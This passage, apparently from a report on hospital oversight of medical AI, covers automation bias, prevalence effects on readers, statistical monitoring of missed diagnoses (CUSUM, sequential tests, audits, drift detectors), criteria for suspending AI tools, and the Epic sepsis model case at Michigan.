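### Harder cases and more disease

In both experiments, the cases that the AI got wrong were also harder for people, as with the retinal photographs in the previous section. Without AI, the hospital clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time where the AI was mostly wrong and 76% where it was mostly right. Their false-negative rates were 31% and 15% respectively. In the wildlife study, people who did not see the AI's answer were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A programme will therefore probably overestimate pathway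 sensitivity if it bases the estimate on its readers' average performance.

Referral also raises the share of people with the disease in the reader's queue, which tends to make readers miss a smaller share of cases. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all mammograms in the screening work during that time showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read the 100 inserted mammograms in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but that difference could be due to chance.

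The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. But the same pattern appears in the laboratory. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a larger shift. Different radiologists reread, without AI, 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital's screening, half of them from women with cancer. Sensitivity rose from 61% at the original screening to 81%, while specificity fell from 98% to 67%. The new readers did not know how many cancers to expect, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed how common cancer was. The new readers also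 had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which may have added to the false alarms.

A real referral queue would have a smaller effect. In the invented programme, 2.5% of referred people have the disease, compared with 0.8% of everyone screened, so most people in the queue are still healthy. Prevalence shifts the other way when a single radiologist reads the examinations that an AI has rated low risk. That reader sees almost no cancer, so their sensitivity may be lower than on an ordinary list.

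Adding an AI can also lengthen the queue for the most demanding decisions. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used records from 45,602 women at two NHS centres to test replacing the second of two readers with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still fell by 36% to 44%. A centre could nevertheless build up a backlog if only a few senior readers can arbitrate.

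### When reviewers see the AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

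| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures count mammograms given the wrong category, not missed cancers. A product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust. Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans with nine readers and 20 cases. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the mark.

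An AI's output can also shift readers towards its own balance of misses and false alarms. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed their readers the AI's scores six weeks later, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI itself had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, at a cut-off taken from ordinary screening. The readers found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found earlier. About a third of their changes from positive to negative were wrong.

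Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial of breast screening, a panel of radiologists discussed every examination that the AI or either of two radiologists had flagged. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report what happened to examinations that only one of the three had flagged.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
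|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| The AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |

The panel recalled a third as many women based on the AI's flags and found twice as many cancers among them. The panel may have chosen the right women to recall, or it may have dismissed other cancers the AI had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers will look for any cancers the panel dismissed after the follow-up period ends.

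Warren and colleagues already had 39 months of follow-up, so they could count such losses. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without it, avoiding about 25 false alarms for each cancer lost. By the reasoning used earlier to set a minimum sensitivity, this trade-off is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

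However, the arbitrators often had good reason to doubt the AI. It had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancers had a recorded location. Most of the 93 cancers were also found only later, and some may have been impossible to confirm at the time.

### What helps reviewers

The best evidence supports hiding unreliable answers, which prevented the extra unnecessary treatments in the hospital experiment. In the wildlife study, showing the AI's answer without the deferral message lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the answer was wrong and raised it by 5.1 when it was right. At those rates, showing the answer improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right on more than 63% of referred cases. The figure for radiologists may differ, but a hospital can check how often its AI is right on referred cases before deciding whether to show the score.

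The evidence on the wording of the message is much weaker. Some clinicians interviewed by Health Education England said they would prefer an AI to give no opinion when it is too uncertain, but this doesn't show that they would decide well without one. The same message may affect people differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people financial problems to solve with an AI's advice. For some of them, the AI twice replied "No advice available." Self-rated experts in this group accepted later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% when the AI had always advised. Among the other participants, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. The advice was always sound, so the experiment does not show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice.

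A sensible referral message would name the condition the AI has not assessed, give the reason and state that this is not a negative result. Even that may not be enough, since the hospital clinicians had confirmed the meaning of a deferral and had to estimate the likelihood of every condition themselves. If the visible scores distracted them, hiding all the scores until the clinician has recorded a first opinion might help, though neither experiment tested this.

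The evidence for training is only indirect, because the clinicians who coped better with deferrals differed from the rest in other ways besides their experience with decision-support tools. Readers in the NHS study thought that training and feedback on confirmed diagnoses would help them know when to trust the AI. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested adding fake targets to a simulated screening task so that people would expect to find more. They found more, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%.

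A second reader mainly reduces false alarms, as in the retinal study. In the NHS study, pairs of readers raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but lowered sensitivity for cancers found at the original screening from 99.1% to 92.3%. Following up anyone whom either reviewer flags, as described earlier, would protect better against misses. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a less drastic approach at another UK centre. The first three readers could not see the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers looked again and were told to recall women even for subtle changes.

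## How can a hospital tell that misses have exceeded the limit?

A hospital can count confirmed misses, but misses add up slowly and come to light late. In the invented programme, a doubling of the miss rate could take almost three years to detect. So hospitals also reread some of the cases that the AI cleared and watch for quicker signs of trouble, such as a jump in the share of people flagged.

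### Why misses are hard to count

Misses are harder to detect than false alarms because nobody tests the people the AI clears. In the invented programme, the AI flags 1,068 people a year, and the follow-up test soon shows that 992 of them are healthy. The AI clears another 8,932 people, four of whom have the disease. The programme's staff learn about those four only if they fall ill and a doctor reports the diagnosis back, and some of them will move away or go to another hospital.

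Hospitals usually use radiologists' reports as a substitute for the true diagnosis. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes two audits of software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The simpler audit reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so it can measure false alarms but can't find misses. The other searches the reports for the diagnosis and ideally sends any disagreement with the AI to an expert, so it can find the AI's misses that a radiologist caught. Suppose the four people whom the AI misses in the invented programme are all among the eight whom the radiologist misses. The second audit would then find none of the AI's misses and put its sensitivity at 100%.

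Larger monitoring schemes can have the same blind spot. According to the trade site The ICE Community, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI service also compares AI outputs with labels taken from reports. Language models can speed up this work, but they can't find a bleed in a report that doesn't mention it. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to monitor a brain-bleed detector that had processed 332,809 head scans.

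### When treatment changes the outcome

Software that predicts an event has a further problem, because a warning that prevents the event looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) works out how this distorts each measure. Suppose software monitors 1,000 inpatients, 100 of whom will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure unless treated. It warns staff about 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. Staff treat all 200 and prevent half of the 80 events.

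| | If nobody acted on the warnings | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Events after a warning | 80 | 40 |
| Events without a warning | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| NPV | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The false-negative rate seems to have risen from 20% to 33%, although the software has missed the same 20 people. A hospital that took this rise to mean worse performance might switch off software that had just prevented 40 events. NPV doesn't change, because it depends only on patients without a warning, whom staff treat as they would have without the software.

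To recover the true sensitivity, the hospital has to add the prevented events back:

sensitivity = 1 − events without a warning / (events recorded + events prevented).

Here that is 1 − 20 / (60 + 40), or 80%. The number of prevented events is hard to determine. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment's effect and how much the number of patients treated has changed since the software arrived. In their simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% and recorded PPV by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. The correction works only if the hospital has recorded everything that affects both who gets treated and who has the event, and nobody can test whether it has. The method also applies only to software that makes one prediction per patient and influences care only through its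 warnings.

A hospital could instead hide the AI's output for a random group of patients and measure sensitivity in that group. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, call this the best approach statistically, but say its ethics need examination. Once staff rely on the AI's warnings, patients whose warnings are hidden may get worse care.

Treatment decisions can also make harmful software look accurate. If software predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withhold treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well.

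Treatment is less likely to distort the error count for diagnostic AI than for software that predicts events, such as a sepsis alert, because a biopsy shows a cancer whether or not the AI flagged it. Treatment can still distort the count if it starts before the reference test, for example if antibiotics clear an infection before the laboratory looks for it.

### Three misses in one quarter

Even a programme that learned everyone's true status at the end of each quarter would struggle with small numbers. The invented programme sees 20 people with the disease per quarter. Suppose its safety limit is a false-negative rate of 5%, or one miss a quarter on average. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k misses is

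C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 20. The chance of three or more misses is 7.5% when the true rate is 5%, and only 32% when the true rate has doubled to 10%. So an alarm at three misses stays silent in two out of three quarters in which the AI misses twice as many people as it should.

| Alarm sounds at | Chance per quarter at a 5% miss rate | Average time between false alarms | Chance per quarter at a 10% miss rate | Average time to detect the doubling |
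|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more misses | 26% | 11 months | 61% | 5 months |
| 3 or more misses | 7.5% | 3.3 years | 32% | 9 months |
| 4 or more misses | 1.6% | 16 years | 13% | 23 months |

An alarm by itself is weak evidence that misses have exceeded the limit. Three misses out of 20 is a rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%. If the miss rate doubles in one quarter out of ten and is normal in the rest, about two in three alarms set to sound at three misses are false. The same alarm detects large failures more reliably, and would sound in 79% of quarters if sensitivity fell to 80%.

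Hospitals that use the same software can pool their counts. Ten programmes of this size would see 200 people with the disease per quarter. An alarm set at 16 misses would then sound in about 4% of quarters if the miss rate were 5%, and 86% if it were 10%. A failure at one hospital could still go unnoticed in the pooled count, so each site also needs its own count.

An overall count of misses can also hide a high miss rate in a small group of patients. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* reports a talk at a 2026 radiology congress in which the researcher Herber described false-negative rates of 70% to 100% in some subgroups during routine use. The subgroups were small, so the true rates are uncertain.

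Real programmes also have to wait for missed cases to be diagnosed. If that takes two years, the average delay before an alarm set at three misses grows from nine months to 33 months. In that time, the programme would see about 220 people with the disease and miss 22 of them instead of 11.

A hospital can shorten the wait by counting only the misses that surface early. Suppose half of them surface within six months. An alarm set at two such misses sounds falsely in 8.8% of quarters and detects a doubling of misses in 26%, so the average delay falls from 33 months to about 17. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut, in which a hospital checks software that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. Counting only the misses that surface early assumes that their share of all misses stays the same.

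### Control charts and sequential tests

Factories have long used control charts to distinguish a real fault from ordinary variation. A chart plots a measure over time, with limits around its normal range, and a value outside the limits triggers an investigation. The quarterly alarm above is a simple version, known as a Shewhart chart. Its weakness is that it uses only the current quarter's count, so two misses every quarter for a year would never trigger an alarm set at three misses.

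A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) carries the evidence forward. For the invented programme, the rule could be

new total = old total + misses this quarter − 1.5,

with any negative total reset to zero. The 1.5 lies halfway between the one miss expected at a 5% rate and the two expected at 10%, so the total tends to stay near zero while the AI works normally and to climb after the rate doubles. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. Misses of 2, 2, 2 and 3 in successive quarters give totals of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, so the alarm sounds in the fourth quarter. A Shewhart alarm at four misses would have stayed silent throughout.

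With the alarm at 3, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 15 years and detects a doubling after 17 months on average. The Shewhart alarm at four misses has almost the same false-alarm rate but takes 23 months to detect a doubling. Lowering the CUSUM alarm to 2 cuts the delay to 12 months but raises the false-alarm rate to one every six years. The choice depends on what the hospital does after an alarm. If it only rereads some images, a false alarm every year or two is acceptable in exchange for a shorter delay, but a hospital that suspends the AI at every alarm needs a setting that gives fewer false alarms.

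Feng and colleagues also describe a chart based on an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent results more weight than old ones. In their simulation, a CUSUM chart detected a change after only five patients. But the software predicted blood pressure 15 minutes ahead, so the exact error for every patient was soon known. In screening, 124 out of 125 people don't have the disease, so they can't add to the count of misses.

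A sequential test suits a single question with a clear starting point, such as whether an updated version misses 5% or 10% of cases. After each person with the disease, the programme divides the probability of the results so far at a 10% miss rate by their probability at a 5% miss rate. Each miss doubles this ratio, and each case found multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The programme concludes that the miss rate is 10% if the ratio reaches 18, and that it is 5% if the ratio falls to about 0.1. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% and the chance of overlooking a doubled miss rate at about 10%. The test needs about 125 people with the disease on average, compared with about 220 for a fixed-size test, but the invented programme still takes more than a year and a half to see 125.

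Repeating an ordinary significance test every quarter is a poor way to monitor misses, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. If that chance is 7.5% per quarter, a programme whose AI works normally has a 61% chance of at least one false alarm within three years.

### Rereading cases that the AI cleared

A random audit doesn't have to wait for people to fall ill. The number of cleared cases that readers must reread to find m misses, on average, is

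m / (share of cleared people with the disease × sensitivity of the rereading).

The table assumes perfect rereading of one year's cleared cases in the invented programme.

| True false-negative rate | Misses among the cleared | Rereads to find one miss | Rereads to find three | Rereads for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 2,230 | 6,700 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 8 | 1,120 | 3,350 | 2,790 |
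| 20% | 16 | 560 | 1,680 | 1,530 |

If the rereaders find only 85% of cases, they need about 2,630 rereads to find one miss at a 5% miss rate. If they also wrongly flag 5% of healthy people, they send about 130 people for unnecessary tests for each miss they find.

An affordable audit can therefore detect only a gross failure when the disease is rare. With 500 rereads a year, the programme has a 90% chance of finding at least one miss if the AI's sensitivity has fallen to 50%, and a 21% chance if the AI is working as designed. Finding no misses in 500 rereads is weak reassurance, because there could still be about 52 among all the people cleared. With 76 cases found by the AI, 52 misses would put its sensitivity at only 59%.

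Audits work much better when wrong negatives are common. In the Stanford brain-bleed data described earlier, about one in four of the product's negatives was wrong, so rereading 100 of them would have found about 26 misses.

A programme can get more from the same effort by concentrating on scores just below the cut-off. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring cleared people include three of the four misses. Readers could reread all 1,000 and a random 500 of the other 7,932, or six cases per working day in total. Each person in the random sample stands for about 16 people, so

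estimated misses = misses in the top group + 16 × misses in the random sample.

If the audit finds three misses in the top group and none in the random sample, the estimate is three misses. A single miss in the sample raises it to 19. The audit is therefore good at detecting a rise in borderline misses, but its estimate of confident misses is very rough. Without the random sample, it would not find any confident misses.

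The audit also has to avoid the reader effects described in the previous section:

1. Software selects the cases at random on the day of the examination, before anyone knows the outcome.
2. The cases join the ordinary reading list without the AI's answer or any sign that they belong to an audit.
3. Staff add some past cases with confirmed disease, to measure how many the rereaders miss.
4. Anyone whom a rereader flags gets the follow-up test promptly, since this may be a patient whom the AI has wrongly sent home.
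5. If the reference test is safe and cheap, as a sputum test is, some people whom both the AI and the rereader cleared take it too.

Without the last step, the audit can't find disease that people also overlook.

### Signals that need no diagnosis

Every examination produces some information straight away, whether or not the person has the disease. The table lists the signals a hospital can follow from the first day.

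| Signal | What a sudden change may mean | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | The scores have shifted, or more people have the disease | Misses among the few people with the disease |
| Share of people referred | The AI is seeing more unfamiliar or unclear images | Confident errors |
| Spread of scores | A new scanner, software version or group of patients | Lost accuracy that leaves the overall spread the same |
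| Image settings and patient details | A change in equipment or in who attends | A change in how the disease appears in similar images |
| Disagreement with readers | The AI or the readers have changed | Errors that both make |

Staff can detect a change in the flag rate quickly because everyone in the programme contributes to it. The invented programme flags about 89 people a month, and chance alone will rarely take that figure below 62 or above 116. If the rate tripled, staff would notice within days.

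In the UK breast-screening programme described earlier, the AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, from 8–13% of women each month to 24–39%. The AI itself did not change, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly moved, so a change in the women was an unlikely explanation. Four machines received the upgrade on different dates between 2016 and 2019, and the image files showed that the jump on each machine matched its upgrade. The Royal College of Radiologists uses the case to argue for checks after every change to scanners or image-processing software.

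That upgrade raised the scores, so the main harm would have been false alarms. An upgrade that lowered them would have caused more misses, and staff might have welcomed the drop in recalls. A fall in the flag rate therefore deserves as much attention as a rise.

The flag rate can also stay normal during a serious failure. If the AI in the invented programme suddenly found only half of the people with the disease, it would flag 36 fewer people a year, or three a month, which nobody could distinguish from chance. If its miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, it would flag only four fewer people a year.

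Disagreement between the AI and readers is a more direct sign of misses, because a case that the AI cleared and a reader flagged may be a miss. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the disagreement rate for collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which could prompt a review of those cases and closer monitoring. Chance could easily explain such a rise if each audit had 100 cases, but probably not if each had 300. Readers need to record their opinion before they see the AI's answer, or automation bias will hide some of the disagreement. If the AI clears cases alone, no reader can disagree with it, so the hospital has to rely on the audit of cleared cases instead.

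### Drift detectors

Researchers have automated the checks on scores and inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the general method. The hospital measures the distance between the distributions of recent data and data from a reference period, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a set limit.

The largest image test shows that a drift alarm doesn't necessarily mean an AI has become less accurate on average. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined the images with the AI's outputs detected the change in patients during the first wave, after a delay, but the AI's area under the ROC curve, averaged over 14 findings, stayed about the same. That average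 can hide a decline for a particular disease, since scores for individual diseases changed more than the average did.

Drift detectors also need many images. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of men in the sample, the detector never picked up the change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it did so once the increase reached 40%. The invented programme would need about five months to collect 4,000 images. Sensitivity also varied by group. The detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65.

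*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a detector of harmful data shifts for an AI that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The test used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The detector compared the AI's outputs between periods and places, so it didn't need data on which patients had died.

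The detector's alarms didn't always match what staff might have expected. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, it found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for clots. With these shifts, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A hospital that watched only for new equipment would have missed the shifts, because the tests hadn't changed.

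The length of the comparison period mattered too. The detector found no shift when it treated the pandemic as one block, but it found one in April 2020 when it used a moving 14-day window. Short windows catch brief changes but require many more comparisons. A test run every day at the usual 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year, often in clusters because the windows overlap.

Subasri and colleagues also found that retraining the model after each alarm worked better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. The reported gain in the area under the curve, 0.44, is doubtful. The area can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or below, little better than guessing. The study was a simulation on past records, so it doesn't show how staff would have responded to the alarms. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*,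 which tested similar methods on retinal photographs, recommends trying such methods on known past shifts in a deployed product before using them live.

Detectors that compare current inputs and scores with those from a reference period cannot count misses. If a disease begins to look different in images that otherwise resemble the old ones, the inputs and scores may hardly change. The detectors can also fail to detect a problem that was there from the start, because the AI may already have been missing too many people during the reference period.

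The fixed set of past cases described earlier gives a direct count of misses immediately, but it can't reveal a change in the hospital's own patients or scanners. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that compared two versions of an AI on the test sets that UK screening uses to check its human readers. Rerunning such a set every month would also reveal unannounced changes in a product that runs on the manufacturer's servers. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers when researchers repeated radiology exam questions months later.

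### How many hospitals monitor their AI?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it after installation, but the figures show little about how well they do so. In a 2024 national survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of these, 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after introducing it, and 58% had done so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a 2026 review, puts the share that monitored at 58.1%, probably counting only hospitals that did so for all or most of their models. It also reports that most of those hospitals had no continuous drift detection.

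These figures probably overstate how many hospitals could detect a rise in missed diagnoses. The survey counted hospitals that had done a single evaluation as well as those that monitored continuously, and its definition of predictive AI included software for billing and scheduling. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, found that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited and that some hospitals are better able to do it than others. Small and independent hospitals may find monitoring hardest, because they have fewer cases in which to detect a change and often fewer staff to analyse them.

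## When should the system be switched off, and how does it come back?

A hospital should suspend an AI when patients can expect more harm with it than without it. Without it, human readers miss some disease and patients wait longer while the readers catch up, so even a faulty AI can be better than none. Many faults also have a milder remedy than suspension, such as sending more cases to human readers or taking the AI off one machine.

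### Responses short of suspension

The right response depends on what has gone wrong and where.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| An alarm that chance could explain, such as three misses in a quarter | Investigate, and reread more of the cases that the AI cleared |
| More misses just below the cut-off, or more unfamiliar images | Refer more cases |
| Scores have moved up or down, but the AI separates sick from healthy as well as before | Change the cut-off and test the new one |
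| The AI separates sick from healthy less well at one site or on one machine | Suspend it there |
| The fault is in the software itself, or nobody can tell which sites it affects | Suspend it everywhere |

Weak evidence is enough to start an investigation, because investigating takes little effort. Referring more cases requires readers with spare capacity. The invented programme refers eight people a day and its readers can review ten, so it could add about 500 referrals a year, starting with the highest-scoring people among those the AI now clears.

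The scores from version 7 of CAD4TB were lower but no less accurate, so either a new cut-off or a return to version 6 would have solved the problem. Neither remedy was available for the Philips mammography machine described earlier, so the sensible response is to stop using the AI on that machine and keep using it on the others.

Performance can also differ between hospitals using the same software. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A hospital group could reasonably suspend such a model at one hospital and keep it at another, but it should check the other sites straight away, because the first site to notice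 a fault may be the one with the most cases.

### When suspension does less harm

The costs used earlier to set referral cut-offs, 500 units for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, also work here:

harm with the AI = 500 × misses + 10 × false alarms

harm without the AI = 500 × readers' misses + 10 × readers' false alarms + harm from delays.

In one quarter, the invented programme screens 2,500 people, 20 of whom have the disease. When everything works, the AI and the readers together miss about two of them and raise 25 false alarms, for a total of about 1,310 units of harm. Readers working alone, with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would miss three and raise 124 false alarms, for a total of 2,740 units. Suspension therefore reduces harm only if the AI and readers together miss more than five of the 20.

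That assumes there are enough readers. If they could do only ten reviews a day, 1,875 people would still be waiting after a quarter without the AI, including 15 with the disease. If waiting does each of those 15 a fifth as much harm as a miss, the harm without the AI rises to 4,240 units, and suspension makes sense only above eight misses in 20. Both figures leave out the cost of readers' time, and including it would favour keeping the AI. A programme that counted only misses and had enough readers would suspend above three misses in 20.

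When an alarm sounds, nobody knows the true miss rate, so the hospital has to weigh the possibilities. Suppose that a fault, if there is one, makes the programme miss ten of the 20, for a harm of 5,250 units. If p is the probability that the fault is real,

expected harm with the AI = p × 5,250 + (1 − p) × 1,310.

This exceeds 2,740 when p is above 36%, and 4,240 when p is above 74%. A hospital with spare readers can therefore suspend the AI on a reasonable suspicion, while one without them has to wait until it is fairly sure. Either hospital should first check whether a smaller step, such as referring more cases, would do less harm than suspending the AI or leaving it running unchanged.

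### Automatic triggers and committees

An automatic trigger suspends the AI as soon as a measurement crosses a limit, at any hour and regardless of anyone's opinion of the product. It suits failures that show quickly and clearly, such as missing scores or a flag rate that triples overnight. It works poorly for small counts of misses. The alarm described earlier, set at three misses a quarter, goes off falsely about once every 3.3 years. A hospital with 20 AI products, each with an alarm like this, would suspend a properly working product about every two months, and staff would soon want to raise the limits.

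A committee can look for other explanations and consider whether readers could cope. But it takes time to meet, and some of its members may have chosen the product. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI at academic medical centres, recommends setting the criteria for taking a tool offline before introducing it, which makes a bad result harder to explain away later. In the chapter's scheme, when a limit is crossed, a governance body decides whether to have the tool repaired or retire it. The scheme doesn't include pausing the tool while the body deliberates, and a repaired tool goes straight back into live use.

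A better arrangement would let either an automatic trigger or the senior clinician on duty suspend the AI provisionally. The committee would then have perhaps two working days to confirm or lift the suspension, and only the committee could approve a restart. The hospital also needs a technical way to switch off one product at one site, and staff who have practised doing it.

### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

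The University of Michigan's hospital suspended the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020 because nurses complained about false alarms. The decision was not based on a count of the sepsis cases it had missed. The model is an AI built into the electronic records of hundreds of American hospitals, and it gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that a score of 6 or more produces an alert at Michigan. The hospital's operations committee chose that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

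Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) say in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee decided to stop using the model. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the paper, chaired the committee.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression against alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Much of the rise in the percentage reflects this drop in patients, since with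 the original number of patients, the same alerts would have come from only 13% of them.

It is unclear whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, who also include Singh, did not measure accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to set off an alert. The pause was defensible either way, because alerts don't help patients if nurses have no time to act on them.

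The misses came to light more than a year later, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covers 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), although it gave alerts in 18% of all stays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. All the stays ended before the pandemic, so the model had been missing most sepsis cases for months before nurses complained. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom quotes Singh as saying that staff would have to assess eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

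According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021), Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning the model needs before use, and that Michigan's threshold was low. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have added to the 1,709 misses. The two sides also disagree about what counts as sepsis. Epic developed the model with billing codes and took the start of treatment as the start of the disease, whereas the researchers used clinical criteria.

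Timing matters just as much. Kamran and colleagues measured the same model at the same threshold in three ways, using 77,582 stays at Michigan.

| Scores counted | Sensitivity | PPV | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

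An area under the curve of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model looked accurate mainly when the evaluation included scores from after doctors had begun to act, when an alert gives them little new information. A safety limit for this kind of software therefore has to specify which alerts come early enough to count.

The pause probably did patients little harm. In the 2018–2019 data, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 17 a month, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Nobody knows how many of these patients an alert would have helped.

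The alerts later resumed. In University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh describes the threshold of 6 as in current use, as do Kamran and colleagues in 2024. Neither source gives a date for the restart or describes any checks before it. The threshold was unchanged, so the alerts may have become bearable again more because the first COVID-19 wave ended than because of any repair.

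Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* states that version 2, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, but also many alerts, a low positive predictive value and large differences between institutions. It recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

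### Why hospitals have stopped other tools

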